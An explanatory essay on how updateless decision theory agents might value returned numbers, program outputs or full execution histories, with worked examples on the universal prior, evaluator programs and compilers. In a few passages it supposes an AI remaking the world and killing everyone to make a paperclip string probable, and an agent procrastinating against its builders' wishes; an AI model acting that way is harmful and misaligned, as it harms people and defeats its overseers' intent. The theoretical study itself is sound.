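The best argument for Slepnev and Nesov's approach is that an agent choosing between actions only needs to rank them. If the number already reflects everything that matters, the agent loses nothing by ignoring the rest of the history. Someone who prefers histories without suffering is still ranking histories, and a number can represent that ranking once the person has it.

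*Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) shows that the program does not have to return a number. Its environment program returns an outcome from a list ranked from best to worst. The agent starts with the best outcome and moves down the list until it can prove that some action leads to the outcome it is considering. In one example, the agent and an identical copy each choose whether to cooperate or defect. The outcomes are 3 for defecting against a cooperator, 2 if both cooperate, 1 if both defect, and 0 for cooperating with a defector. Neither action leads to 3, because the copy always makes the same choice. Cooperating leads to 2, so the agent cooperates. Any other labels in the same order would give the same result. This works only if the agent can prove what will follow from each action. An uncertain agent has to compare,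 say, a sure 2 with an even chance of 3 or 0, and to do that it also needs to know how much better one outcome is than another.

Defining utility as the returned number also allows short proofs. The history of `world()` includes the run of `agent()`, which is one of its subroutines. To prove exactly which history would follow from returning 1, the agent would have to trace its own steps, including the search for that proof. Lemma 1 avoids this because it is only about the returned number. However, a utility function on histories allows equally short proofs if it depends only on the final balance, as in Dai's counterfactual mugging. If `world()` returned a number that depended on every step of the agent's thinking, proofs about that number would be as hard as proofs about histories. The proofs are short because they ignore details of the execution, so this advantage doesn't help someone who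 cares about those details.

Dai's U has to assign values to histories that will never occur. In *Controlling constant programs*, Nesov also suggests that the agent can value only the actual environment and use the definition of the actual utility to work out what its rejected options would have been worth. Nobody then needs to list those values separately, but the designer still has to decide what is valuable when writing `world()`, because the definition must contain enough information for the agent to work out the values.

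### Should the world and the preference be one program?

In a later discussion with Slepnev and Nesov, a commenter accepted most of this model but kept the world program separate from the preference function "for clarity's sake". The commenter argued that an agent needs both, though people often combine them into one function. In the commenter's version, the decision theory takes the world program's source code as input and outputs a strategy, which the world program takes as input.

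Most of the disagreement that followed was about whether the world program should take an input. Slepnev said it should not, because people live inside the world they are trying to control. The commenter objected that this allows "stupid problems", such as a world that pays a dollar only if the source code of the agent's decision theory is a prime number. Slepnev conceded that no agent could control every such world, and thought one might care only about a class of fair ones. Nesov did not see the prime-number world as a problem, because an agent in it could correctly conclude that its action made no difference. His main point was that UDT exists to work out how the world depends on the agent, and that a world program with a ready-made input assumes this has already been done.

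None of this is a reason to combine the world with the preference. One can leave the agent inside a program with no inputs, as Slepnev wanted, and still apply a separate function to whatever the program does, as Dai's theory does. The separation is also practical. If two people live in the same world but want different things, Slepnev's model needs two versions of `world()`, while the commenter's needs one world program and two preference functions. A participant in the 2010 thread argued similarly about games that an agent's preferences are data about the agent rather than about the world.

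Once the two are separate, what the preference function should take as its input is an open question, whereas the choice is already made when a program returns its own utility. The input could be the returned value, the execution history, or something else, such as the strings of bits that programs output, which Slepnev also tried.

### Later formal work

Later work on proof-based agents also treated utility as the value a program returns. Benson-Tilsen describes a universe that "evaluates to a utility" after the agent acts, and assumes that any two agents that take the same action get the same utility. *From halting oracles to modal logic* (2015) has a universe program that returns 10 for one action and 5 for the other, "in the usual style of proof-based UDT". It then translates the agent and the universe into provability logic, a formal language for reasoning about what a system can prove.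 The translation has symbols for the agent's action and the resulting outcome, but none for the steps in between. This makes the agent's behaviour much easier to calculate, but leaves no way to state a preference about those steps.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the safety of advanced AI, published Benson-Tilsen's paper and Soares and Fallenstein's. Soares and Fallenstein describe the environment as an algorithm that contains the agent and computes its expected utility, as in Slepnev's `world()`. They present the proof search as a definition of good choice rather than a practical method, and note that it can fail when applied to other algorithms. Suppose the actions High, Med and Low lead to 3, 2 and 1, and the agent's code always returns Low. One can prove that the code does not return Med, so one can also prove that if it returns Med, the result is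 3. A search that considers Med first will therefore recommend Med.

More recent work is less uniform. In 2025, Demski and colleagues replaced proof search with expected utility, where utility is a random variable that need not be any program's output. *Geometric UDT* (2025) puts the correct values into the world as propositions, so an agent's uncertainty about its values becomes uncertainty about the world. Like Nesov's approach, it makes no sharp separation between the two, but it does not require a program that returns a number.

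*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) studies programs that read each other's source code before they act. The field comes from game theory rather than UDT, but its agents rely on the same kind of proof search. The paper's results are theorems verified by the proof checker Lean. Each program returns an action, and a payoff function assigns each player a number for the pair of actions. This separates the world from the preferences, as the commenter wanted, but the payoff still depends only on what the programs return.

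Two programs in the paper show how much this leaves out. CliqueBot cooperates if its opponent's code is identical to its own. DupocBot, short for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation", cooperates only if it can find a proof, within a length limit, that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two CliqueBots cooperate after comparing code, and two DupocBots with a large enough limit cooperate after a long search through possible proofs, but both pairs receive the same payoffs.

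## Utility over which outputs are produced

A utility function over the histories of many programs has to recognize people like Fred however those programs represent them. In *A way of specifying utility functions for UDT* (2011), Slepnev called Dai's formulation good and general but raised this difficulty, adding that even paperclips would be hard to detect in the history of an arbitrary physics program.

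Slepnev avoids this problem by having the agent value strings of bits instead of histories. The set of all programs defines a weighting of strings called the universal prior, and the agent tries to increase the weight of the strings it likes. So its preferences are about which outputs programs produce.

### Making a string more probable

The universal prior, or Solomonoff prior, gives any string a probability before there is any evidence. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* defines the probability of a string A, written P(A), as the total weight of all the Turing machines (idealised computers) that output A when run with no input. Each extra bit in a machine's description halves its weight.

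Suppose that only three programs output either A, which describes a paperclip, or B, which describes a staple:

| Program | Length in bits | Weight | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staple program | 2 | 1/4 | B |
| Paperclip program | 3 | 1/8 | A |
| Agent's program | 3 | 1/8 | whichever the agent picks |

P(A) is 1/8 + 1/8 = 1/4 if the agent picks A and 1/8 if it picks B, so an agent that wants to maximize P(A) picks A.

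In the real case, the programs include one that runs our physics, and longer ones that run our physics and then output what is at a particular place. An agent in our world can affect what these programs output by changing the world. Slepnev imagines somebody asking a UDT agent with an Internet connection to maximise the probability of a string that describes a paperclip's shape. The agent would remake our world until it "looks like a paperclip from as many points of view as possible".

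Slepnev compares this UDT agent to AIXI, a theoretical agent that treats itself as separate from its environment. Both would be willing to kill everyone. But AIXI might dig up its own processor for the silicon, while the UDT agent probably wouldn't, because it would notice that it was running inside one of the programs.

The universal prior has a fixed definition, but the agent can influence it just as it influences `world()`, whose code is also fixed. Slepnev describes this as picking from several possible universal priors. P(A) is still a single number, as in Nesov's approach, but no program could return it exactly, because the prior is uncomputable. Its definition also refers to every program's output, rather than to one world.

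### A balance between paperclips and staples

Slepnev also considers an agent that wants a healthy balance between paperclips and staples, and so tries to minimise |P(A) − P(B)|. With the three programs above:

- If the agent picks A, P(A) = 1/4 and P(B) = 1/4, so the difference is 0.
- If the agent picks B, P(A) = 1/8 and P(B) = 3/8, so the difference is 1/4.

The agent picks A. An agent that liked paperclips would do the same, so this choice alone doesn't distinguish the two goals. But suppose the staple program and the paperclip program exchange outputs. The programs the agent can't affect now give A a weight of 1/4 and B a weight of 1/8. Picking A makes the two weights differ by 1/4, and picking B makes them equal. The agent that wants a balance therefore switches to B, while the agent that likes paperclips still picks A.

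No average of utilities for the individual programs can produce this switch. The staple and paperclip programs would add the same amount to such an average whichever string the agent picked, so their outputs couldn't affect the agent's preference between A and B as the output of its own program. Maximising P(A) does maximise such an average, with utility 1 for each program that outputs A and 0 for the rest. The balance goal is non-separable, like the preference for a product of chocolate bars. Slepnev notes that these goals don't always look like utility maximisation from inside the multiverse of programs.

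The weights also depend on the programming language. In a language where the staple program took 3 bits instead of 2, the difference would be 1/8 whichever string the agent picked, so the agent would have no preference.

### Reading a string out of a world

Slepnev's scheme relies on programs that read strings out of physical states. One commenter objected that a description of the quantum state of a memory chip looks nothing like the string stored on the chip. Another replied that a relatively short program could convert one into the other. Others doubted this, because specifying how to find and interpret the memory might take more data than specifying the universe and the memory's contents together. To see the difficulty, they suggested using Golly, a program that runs Conway's Game of Life, in which the cells of a grid switch on and off by simple rules. Golly includes a pattern that works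 as a computer, and the exercise was to run it for a while and then try to extract the contents of its memory from the raw data. The commenter who had proposed the short program conceded the point, having imagined a universe that contained only the memory.

The objection matters because a program can output A without decoding a real copy of it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that A is 1,000 bits long, and that finding and decoding a real copy takes 5,000 bits of instructions on top of the physics. Another program could run the same physics, check one bit in an easily described place, and print A if that bit was 1. This would take the 1,000 bits of A and perhaps 300 more to find the place. The program would be 3,700 bits shorter than the one that decodes a real copy, so it would have 2^3,700 times the weight. The agent could then increase P(A) far more by setting that bit than by making anything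 shaped like a paperclip. (A program that printed A regardless would be shorter still, but the agent can't affect it, so it doesn't affect the agent's choice.) If A were 100,000 bits long, the program that decodes a real copy would have the greater weight. So the scheme might work for a sufficiently detailed string, but the agent would then have to reproduce all of that detail exactly.

In *Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions* (2015), Vanessa Kosoy develops a similar scheme, in which the utility function applies to the infinite bit sequences that programs can output. Her example is an agent that should want gliders, small patterns that travel across the Game of Life's grid, in any universe. The designer chooses a code that translates between Game of Life histories and bit sequences. The utility function decodes each sequence, rewards gliders in the parts that obey the game's rules, and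 penalizes cells that break them.

This utility function doesn't have to search a physics program for gliders. If somebody is running the Game of Life on a laptop, there is a program that simulates our universe, extracts the laptop's grid and outputs it in the right format. The simpler the extraction, the more weight the program has. Kosoy infers that an agent with human concepts in place of gliders would care about anything with a simple decoding into those concepts, including biological humans and emulated brains. The utility function still depends on the code, and a commenter pointed out that a perverse code could make the agent behave absurdly. Kosoy replied that such a code would have to be about as complicated as a programming language that had the same effect.

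Infinite sequences also let the agent value programs that never halt, since such a program can still print bits forever. But Kosoy has to restrict the utility function. Suppose an agent gets utility 1 if it ever presses a button and 0 if it never does. It can always put off pressing the button without losing anything, so it may never press it. Kosoy rules out this preference because the sequences in which the agent presses the button later and later approach the one in which it never does, yet the utility is 1 for all of them and 0 for their limit. A preference with a deadline, or one that assigns less utility to later presses, would be acceptable.

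### Happy brain states

Slepnev called the idea scary because well-meaning people might work out which computational descriptions of a human brain correspond to happiness, then ask an AI to make those strings as probable as possible. Slepnev thought this could work if done correctly, and might even be better than an unfriendly AI, but that we would still lose many human values.

A string describing a happy brain at one moment leaves out most of what people value in a life, such as whether their happiness is based on anything true. An agent that valued such strings could also repeat the same few states wherever short programs would locate them. It wouldn't need to make people happy, because a program that reads the description from a disk adds to the description's probability just as one that reads it from a living brain does.

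Paul Christiano's *Hazards for formal specifications* (2011) warns of a related problem with defining a person by the shortest program that outputs their behaviour. If the universe follows simple laws, that program may be mostly a description of the whole universe, and we would learn nothing about the person alone. Slepnev credits Christiano with some of the ideas behind the post.

### Loss over which computations run

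In late 2021, Kosoy and Alexander Appel published a theory called infra-Bayesian physicalism. Kosoy explains in Daniel Filan's interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022) that the agent models the universe from the outside and then looks for places where its own source code is running. The agent plans for the worst case within a set of probability distributions.

In this theory, the universe runs a computation if the universe's physical state depends on the result. If somebody lays out 63 stones in a 7 by 9 grid, only one answer to 7 × 9 fits the facts, so the universe runs that multiplication. The agent tries to minimise a loss that depends on which computations the universe runs and what they return, but not on where they run.

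The original version has a monotonicity rule, under which running more computations never increases the loss. If an agent cares only about seeing a red room and seeing a green room, no outcome can be worse for it than seeing neither or better than seeing both. The rule arises because an agent can learn that a program is running, but can't rule out that it is running somewhere at a scale too small to see. Simulating Fred's miserable week adds a computation, so the agent can't treat the simulated Fred's existence as net-negative. Kosoy and Appel found this odd, since people can imagine worlds that such a life makes worse.

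Marcus Ogren posted *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* in April 2025. It gives new definitions without the monotonicity rule and credits Kosoy with the mathematics. A hypothesis can now include the claim that certain programs are not running, so running one can increase the loss. An agent that expected a detailed simulation of Fred to be bad could predict him with rules of thumb instead.

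### Hidden computations and transcripts

In Kosoy's 2015 scheme, a program can simulate a universe for some time, discard the results and output only what happens next. The later part of a universe's history then counts as a separate output, with more weight if its starting time is easy to describe. Dai, commenting on the post, considered a program whose output starts 3^^^3 seconds after the beginning, a number that has a short description but is far too large to write out in digits. The program would still have to compute all the earlier seconds. Dai asked, "Why care only about the output bits, and not the internal computations?" If the internal computations mattered too, the output would be a tiny share of what the agent cared about.

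Dai also doubted that the universal prior's weights represent how much we should care about each part of the multiverse, and suggested that they might only limit how much a being of finite complexity can care. Kosoy replied that only the product of weight and utility is meaningful, so choosing a different universal machine amounts to choosing a different utility function. This answers Dai's question about which machine to use, but it gives no reason to ignore the steps that a program doesn't output.

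A designer can make some of those steps matter again by valuing transcripts. For any program that halts, the universal prior includes a longer one that runs it and prints its execution history. In the adding example, a program that ran `world()` and printed each running total would print a 7 only if the agent returned 2. An agent that objected to the 7 could try to make that output less probable by returning 1. If the agent used a short list of programs instead of the whole prior, the list might not include one that printed the totals, and the objection would then have no effect.

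An agent could give a low value to any string that records the thoughts of a man named Fred during a miserable week. One program might output this string by simulating Fred and printing each state, while another copies it from a file. An agent that values only outputs has to treat the two programs alike, so if it avoids the simulation because of the string, it must object equally to copying the file, even if copying causes no suffering.

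## When a returned number can express a preference about histories

An agent that only tries to increase a returned number can still avoid a painful computation, as long as the number goes down when the pain occurs. Whether such a number exists is mostly a mathematical question, and the answer depends on whether the designer must use the number the world program already returns or may write a new program that returns a different one.

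### Program W

Suppose that `suffer(1000)` simulates a mind in pain for 1,000 steps, and that `erase()` clears the memory the simulation used. Let W be this program:

```
def W():
    if agent() == 1:
        suffer(1000)
        erase()
        return 10
    else:
        return 9
```

| Agent returns | W returns | Painful steps | Output minus 0.01 per painful step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1,000 | 0 |
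| 2 | 9 | 0 | 9 |

An agent that values W's output returns 1, while one that also subtracts 0.01 for each painful step returns 2. Any penalty above 0.001 per step leads the agent to return 2, because the 1,000 painful steps add only one point.

W, the lemma and the evaluator programs below follow from the definitions in posts by Dai, Slepnev and Nesov, but do not come from those writers themselves.

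### Equal outputs, equal values

Let U be a utility function on some set of halting histories. By the lemma, one can write U as a function g of the output alone exactly when U gives equal values to any two histories in the set with equal outputs.

If U(E) = g(output of E) for every history E, then histories with the same output have the same utility. Conversely, suppose that histories with the same output always have the same utility. For each output y that occurs in the set, let g(y) be the utility of any history with output y. The choice of history doesn't matter because all histories with output y have the same utility, so U(E) = g(output of E) for every E.

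If U fails this condition, rescaling it doesn't help, because any rescaling that preserves the order of the agent's preferences also keeps unequal values unequal.

If someone cares only about W's result, their utility function meets the condition on any set of histories, and W's returned value already expresses it. A utility function that includes concern for the simulated mind also meets the condition here, but only trivially, because W has just two possible histories and their outputs differ (10 and 9). Setting g(10) = 0 and g(9) = 9 gives the right choice, but only because an output of 10 happens to be a reliable sign of pain.

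In McAllister's version of the theory, U covers every history that a program might have as far as its designers know. Suppose they think that `suffer` may be broken, so that W might return 10 without simulating anything. The painless history then has utility 10 and the painful one 0, although both have the same output. By the lemma, no g can express this preference. The same is true if we change W to return 10 in both branches.

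If U depends only on outputs, the agent can group histories with the same output, so it needs only the probabilities of the outputs. Suppose there is a 5% chance that `suffer` is broken. An agent that values the output expects 10 from returning 1, whatever that chance is. An agent that objects to the pain expects 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 from returning 1, and still returns 2.

### Evaluator programs

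The designer can put the objection into a returned number by writing a second program, V, that runs W and scores its history:

```
def V():
    history = record(W)
    return output(history) - 0.01 * painful_steps(history)
```

The function `record` runs W one step at a time and saves every state, so the call to `erase()` inside W removes nothing from the record. Then `painful_steps` counts the saved states in which the simulated mind is in pain.

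Suppose Slepnev's proof-searching agent from *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* has V as its world program. It can prove two moral arguments:

- If the agent returns 1, the record contains 1,000 painful steps and an output of 10, so V returns 10 − 10 = 0.
- If the agent returns 2, the record contains no painful steps and an output of 9, so V returns 9.

Both proofs use only the code of V and W. The record also contains the agent's own steps, since W calls the agent, but `painful_steps` ignores them, so the proofs don't depend on their number. A score that depended on those steps would be much harder to prove anything about. As in Newcomb's problem, if the formal system is sound, it proves no other values for either action. The agent compares 0 with 9 and returns 2.

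V might store W as text for `record` to interpret, so that no call to `agent()` is visible in V's code. This doesn't stop the agent, which, as Slepnev remarked, can "unscramble" a program if the formal system can prove it equivalent to one the agent can handle. But the proofs get longer because they also have to establish what `record` does, so an agent with a limit on proof length might handle W but not V.

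The same construction works for any program that halts whatever the agent does and any computable utility function on its histories. It also works for a finite list of programs, because the evaluator can run them all before returning a number. Dai's counterfactual mugging program in *Towards a New Decision Theory* has no return statement, but an evaluator can run it once for heads and once for tails and return the average balance. For the agent that cares about the product of the chocolate in two programs, an evaluator can run both and return the product of the amounts.

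For Dai's urn, the evaluator is a program that plays the game for all 3,628,800 orders in which the ten balls could come out and returns the average score. The best possible average is about −7.98, the base-2 logarithm of 1/252, because there are 252 equally likely orders of colours. Nobody has to run the program, since the agent only proves things about it.

A returned number can therefore express any computable utility function on halting histories, if the designer may write a new program. One commenter on Slepnev's *What a reduction of “could” could look like* had described a similar combination, in which someone who knows a program that computes the universe, and can state a utility function over its results, can give both to an agent like Slepnev's.

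The new program, V, no longer describes only the world. If W's output is the number of sacks of grain in a barn, the barn holds 10 sacks or 9. The 0 that V returns is not an amount of anything in that world. Nesov would not consider this a loss, since he already regarded the world program as a way of computing utility. But a reader who wants to know what happens in the world has to examine V's code.

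V also doesn't make the preference easier to specify. Slepnev worried about how to detect people in the history of an arbitrary physics program, and whoever writes `painful_steps` faces the same problem. For computable utilities on halting histories, Dai's scheme and Slepnev's can express the same preferences but differ in where the designer writes them down. Running V may make a moral difference, since it goes through all of W's steps, including the painful ones, but that depends on what makes a computation suffer.

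### Snapshots

An agent that values only outputs can still take the whole history into account if its list of programs is long enough. For any number t, there is a program that runs W for t steps and returns W's state at that point, or its final state if W has already halted. Each intermediate state of W is therefore the output of some other program.

For the two adding programs, the snapshot after two steps is (3, 3) when counting up and (7, 2) when counting down. The five snapshots from the start to step 4 contain everything in a column of the table. An agent that objects to a running total of 7 can look for a 7 among these five outputs.

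The lemma explains why this always works for halting programs. If two histories differ, they differ at some step, so their snapshots for that step differ too. Histories that agree on every snapshot are therefore identical and have the same utility. This satisfies the lemma's condition, so a function of the snapshots can express any utility function on histories.

That function may have to look at several snapshots together. It can subtract 0.01 for each painful step by scoring each snapshot separately. But if the agent wants every state to follow correctly from the one before, it has to compare neighbouring snapshots. A scheme that scores each output separately, such as the one Kosoy proposes in *Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions*, would need a program that prints the whole history.

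The agent also needs a weight for each snapshot. A designer who writes the list by hand can give every step the same weight. The universal prior gives less weight to snapshots that take more bits to locate. A typical step among the first 10^30 takes about 100 bits to specify, so its snapshot has around 2^100 times less weight than one that takes only a few bits to locate. An hour of pain would then matter more if its date were easier to describe.

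Dai had noted this effect in an earlier comment, and Yudkowsky had found it suspicious that later events should count for less merely because it takes more information to locate them. Kosoy disagreed, arguing that without some penalty for distant places, "Boltzmann brains" would dominate the agent's utility. These are hypothetical brains that form by chance from random fluctuations, and in a large enough universe they could vastly outnumber ordinary ones. Dai agreed that there had to be some penalty, though not necessarily this one.

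### Worlds that never halt

If the world never halts, an evaluator that records the whole history before scoring it will never return anything. Each snapshot still needs only finitely many steps, but there are infinitely many of them.

One repair is to discount later days. Suppose the world runs forever and each day gets a score from 0 (bad) to 1 (good). The designer takes a weighted average of these scores, giving each day 0.999 times the weight of the day before. The first 4,603 days, about twelve and a half years, then carry 99% of the weight, so an evaluator that stops there is within 0.01 of the true value. It can run longer for more accuracy.

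This changes the preference, because the same pain counts for only about 37% as much if it happens 1,000 days later. The evaluator therefore doesn't compute the preference of someone who thinks pain is equally bad whenever it occurs.

Discounting also means the evaluator returns approximations to a number that may have infinitely many decimal places. Benson-Tilsen's version of Slepnev's model allows any real number as a utility, but the agent then has to find the largest one. It can tell π from 22/7 by the third decimal place. But if two definitions give the same number, the agent could compare decimals forever without learning that they are equal.

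*Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT* (2012) raises this problem and concludes that even an oracle does not solve it for all real numbers (cousin_it is Slepnev's username). If programs can approximate both numbers to any precision, the agent can ask a halting oracle whether a search for a difference between them would ever halt. But some real numbers have no such program.

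In the post's solution, the agent spends a fixed time proving lower bounds of the form "if the agent returns a, the utility is at least u", where u is a fraction, and then takes the action with the highest u. Suppose one action is worth π and the other is worth 3.14. Given enough time, the agent proves that the first is worth at least 3.141. If the formal system is sound, the agent cannot act on a false bound for the other action, for the same reason that Slepnev's agent cannot act on a false moral argument.

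This brings back the arbitrary limit that Slepnev wanted to remove. If the time is too short, the agent may not find the bound that matters. A commenter suggested that the agent also prove upper bounds, and act only once the ranges for different actions no longer overlap. The post's author objected that a quick proof that the agent won't take only the closed box in Newcomb's problem would let it assign that action a utility of exactly 0, and it would then take both boxes. Adding the chicken rule prevents this. But if two actions are worth exactly the same, their ranges always overlap, so the agent never acts unless its designer tells it to ignore differences below some size.

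### A button that nobody ever presses

Some preferences about infinite histories cannot be approximated. In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020), Abram Demski considers a preference much like the one about a button that Kosoy rules out. The agent can press the button on any day, and it gets 10 if it ever does and −10 if it never does. Demski calls a utility function computable if a program can read a history and, for any margin of error, print a number within that margin of the history's utility and halt.

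The button preference does not meet this definition. Suppose a program could compute it to within 1. Given a history without a press, the program would have to stop eventually, say after reading 500 days, and print a number close to −10. It would print the same number for a history in which the agent first presses the button on day 501, whose correct utility is 10. Therefore no evaluator can return this utility, even approximately.

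Kosoy's scheme lets a designer set a deadline, so that the agent gets 10 only if it presses the button within 1,000 days. An evaluator then needs to read only the first 1,000 days of the history, but pressing on day 1,001 counts as never pressing. Kosoy defended ruling out preferences without such a limit when Dai pointed out that an AI might have to decide whether to look for an algorithm that may not exist. Kosoy replied that the AI needn't know whether the search would ever succeed, because after some time a success would no longer be worth the resources spent on it.

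A designer who won't accept a deadline could give the evaluator a halting oracle. The evaluator would use it to check whether a program that runs the world until the first press ever halts, and return 10 or −10 accordingly. But the oracle works only for ordinary programs, so the evaluator needs a more powerful one if the world contains an agent that also consults the oracle. It would also need a more powerful oracle to determine whether the agent presses the button on infinitely many days.

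Even with an exact evaluator, an agent can have no best choice. Suppose pressing on day t is worth 10 − 1/t and never pressing is worth −10. Pressing is worth 9 on the first day, 9.5 on the second and 9.9 on the tenth, so it is always better to wait one more day, but an agent that waits forever gets −10.

In Demski's alternative, the agent assigns values directly to events, such as "I press the button at some point", and revises them as it goes along. It doesn't need a utility for each complete history. If an event can happen in two ways, its value has to be the average of the values of those two ways, weighted by their probabilities.

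As an invented example, suppose an agent gives a probability of 1/2 to never pressing the button, 1/4 to pressing it on day 1, 1/8 to day 2, and so on. Its expected utility starts at 0. After one day without a press, the probability that it will ever press falls to 1/3 and its expected utility falls to about −3.3. After two days, they fall to 1/5 and −6. The agent can calculate all of this without inspecting an infinite history. Pressing the button at once is worth 10, so the agent presses it.

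A reviewer objected under the article that this example is unusually convenient. Suppose someone picks a program at random on the first day, and the button is pressed on day n if the program halts after exactly n steps. A computer can easily simulate this process. But the probability that the button is ever pressed is the probability that a random program halts, which no program can compute. So the agent's expected utility is uncomputable, and so is its utility.

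Demski also admits that an agent of this kind could procrastinate forever if waiting had some benefit, while coherently believing that it would eventually press the button. If humans had built the agent, they might strongly object.

### Infinitely many programs

Dai's list of programs may be infinite. If utilities lie between 0 and 1, and the programs have weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, an evaluator can run the first ten programs and be within 0.001 of the total. Without a limit on utilities, they could double as fast as the weights halve, so each program would add the same amount and the total would be infinite. But the limit also means that some outcomes cannot be much better than others, however large they are.

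It also needs every program to halt, or at least to have a value that the evaluator can approximate. The universal prior includes programs that run forever, and no evaluator can identify all of them in advance. An evaluator can estimate P(A), the weight of a string A, by running more and more programs for longer and longer and adding to its total whenever one of them outputs A. This total is always a lower bound on P(A), but the evaluator can't determine how far below P(A) it is.

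The agent in *A way of specifying utility functions for UDT* that simply wants A to be probable can compare the lower bounds it proves for each action. The agent that wants a balance between paperclips and staples has a harder problem, because the next program to halt might output either string, so the difference between P(A) and P(B) might grow or shrink. To bound that difference, the agent has to prove that certain programs will never output one of the strings, or else use an oracle.

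### Utilities that no program can compute

Nesov's definition by axioms covers the remaining cases because it doesn't require a program to return the utility. The designer can add a definition to a formal theory, such as "U is 10 if the agent presses the button on some day, and −10 otherwise". An agent that can press the button today can prove in a few lines that doing so makes U equal to 10. The same method covers the universal prior, and it covers infinite totals if the designer has defined them.

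The drawback is that the agent can use only what it can prove. Suppose the agent never presses the button, but the axioms are not strong enough to prove this. The axioms for the whole numbers also hold in structures that contain extra "numbers" larger than every ordinary whole number. In at least one of these structures, the agent presses the button on a day with one of the extra numbers, after every ordinary day, and U is 10. So the axioms don't determine whether U is 10 or −10, even though the designer meant only ordinary days. Demski compares the procrastinating agent's belief that it will eventually press the button to a belief in such numbers, which is also logically consistent.

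If an action has no provable utility, Slepnev's agent gives up. An agent that uses probabilities could continue, but it would need a way to assign probabilities to statements that its axioms can neither prove nor refute.

Kosoy doubts that UDT needs uncomputable worlds. In the discussion with Dai, she imagined an alien artifact that seems to be a halting oracle and whose answers always agree with what mathematicians can prove. She thought the simplest hypothesis would be that the artifact relies on proofs too, possibly from a stronger theory than ours. She also argued that no program could confirm that an infinite sequence of answers was uncomputable. If a program's confidence tends to 1 on one particular sequence and to 0 on every other, then that sequence is computable.

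Dai replied that enough tests could rule out any simple theory, and that the hypothesis that the artifact was a true oracle should become more and more likely. This could not happen if the AI initially assigned that hypothesis zero probability. Dai wanted much stronger arguments before building a zero prior into an AI.

Dai suggested defining the universal prior with machines that have oracles, so that some uncomputable worlds would also have positive weight. This prior would still leave out some worlds, because a machine with an oracle cannot solve the halting problem for machines with the same oracle. Dai did not know how to get a UDT agent to care about all possible mathematical structures.

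## Which steps count as the history

The evaluator V subtracts value for each painful step of W, so whoever writes V has to know what W's steps are. These depend not only on W's code but also on the language of the code, the machine that runs it, and how finely one divides up the run. The output is more stable, because a correct translation of a program returns the same value. If a preference about histories can change whenever somebody translates the program, it may depend on something that nobody cares about.

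### Compiling W

A compiler translates a program into instructions that a particular machine can carry out, and an optimising compiler can also remove steps that do not affect the output. The simulated pain in W has no effect on the number that W returns, so the compiler may delete the simulation. The new program still returns 10 or 9, but it has no painful steps.

A draft of the standard for the C++ programming language allows this in its chapter *General principles*. It defines an imaginary "abstract machine" and describes how programs run on it. A real computer need not copy the abstract machine's structure, but it must produce the same observable behaviour. Programmers call this the "as-if" rule. Observable behaviour consists of the data in files when the program ends, the exchange of prompts and input with a user, and any use of memory that the programmer has marked "volatile". For example,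 a compiler may skip part of a calculation if it can work out that the result is not used and that skipping it has no observable effect.

If an agent subtracts 0.01 for each painful step, optimising W changes what the agent should do. With W as written, the agent returns 2. With the optimised program, returning 1 is worth 10 and returning 2 is still worth 9, so the agent returns 1.

Under the as-if rule, W and its optimised version are interchangeable. In Dai's theory they are different programs with different histories, and an agent may prefer one of them. Anyone who worries about the simulated mind has good reason to side with Dai, because a computer running the optimised code never stores any state of that mind. But the agent then has to know which code the computer runs. If its list contains W as written but the computer runs the optimised code, the agent will give up a point to prevent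 pain that would never have occurred.

If a program returned Fred's decision, the compiler could not simply delete the simulation of Fred, but it could run the simulation itself and replace it with "return 1". The painful steps would then be in the compiler's execution history, and an agent with only the compiled program on its list would not count them.

The abstract machine can also allow a program more than one history. C++ does not specify the order in which a program evaluates a function's arguments, so one program with one input can have several permitted executions.

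Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* gives no rule for what counts as a step. The steps of the post's urn program also depend on the version of Python. The program divides one whole number by another to choose a ball. Python 2 drops the remainder and the program continues. Python 3 returns a decimal number, which it does not accept as a position in a list, so the program stops with an error on the second draw.

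Machines also differ in how much they do in one step. Suppose the penalty is 0.0015 per painful step. If the simulation takes 1,000 steps, returning 1 is worth 10 − 1.5 = 8.5, so the agent returns 2. On a machine that does twice as much per step, the simulation takes 500 steps. Returning 1 is then worth 9.25, so the agent lets the simulation run. Yet the simulated mind presumably goes through the same experience on both machines.

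Standish (2016), in *The Movie Graph Argument Revisited*, reasons from computationalism, the view that minds are nothing more than computational processes. Standish concludes that correct versions of a program in different languages should produce the same conscious experience, even though they use a machine's registers (its small, fast stores of data) in very different ways. So even someone who thinks suffering lies in the process has reason to ignore many details of the history.

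### Programs inside other programs

The function `record` in V is an interpreter, a program that reads another program's code and carries it out. Each step of W takes the interpreter many steps, because it has to find the next instruction, work out what it means and update a table of W's variables. W's states are still there, but in a different format and with other steps in between. A function that checks for painful states in the form they have when W runs directly might find none. It would be odd for an agent to stop objecting to the pain for that reason.

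The universal dovetailer, which Standish credits to Bruno Marchal, is a program that runs every program. It can't finish one before starting the next, because some never halt, so it takes turns. Schmidhuber (1997), in *A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything*, describes a schedule in which program 1 gets every second step, program 2 gets every second step of those remaining, and so on:

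| Dovetailer's step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program it advances | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |

Program 20 gets only about one step in a million, but the dovetailer runs forever, so it eventually reaches every step of every program. The dovetailer's code is also very short. Schmidhuber points out that computing all universes takes much less information than computing one arbitrarily chosen universe, because the program for a single universe usually has to specify all its random details.

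The dovetailer never returns anything, so it is useless as a world program in a return-value scheme. In a history scheme, its single history contains the histories of all programs. That history includes infinitely many painful steps whatever the agent does, so subtracting 0.01 for each one gives every choice the same infinitely bad total. The agent therefore has to weight the programs inside the dovetailer. It also has to avoid counting W repeatedly, because the dovetailer runs a copy of itself, and that copy runs W again.

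Standish notes that the dovetailer is the same for two different experiences, because it contains both. Minds would depend on particular computations inside it. Likewise, a preference about Fred would have to pick out the runs of Fred's simulation in the dovetailer's history, so the designer needs a rule for when one program's history contains another's.

### Fixing a reference machine

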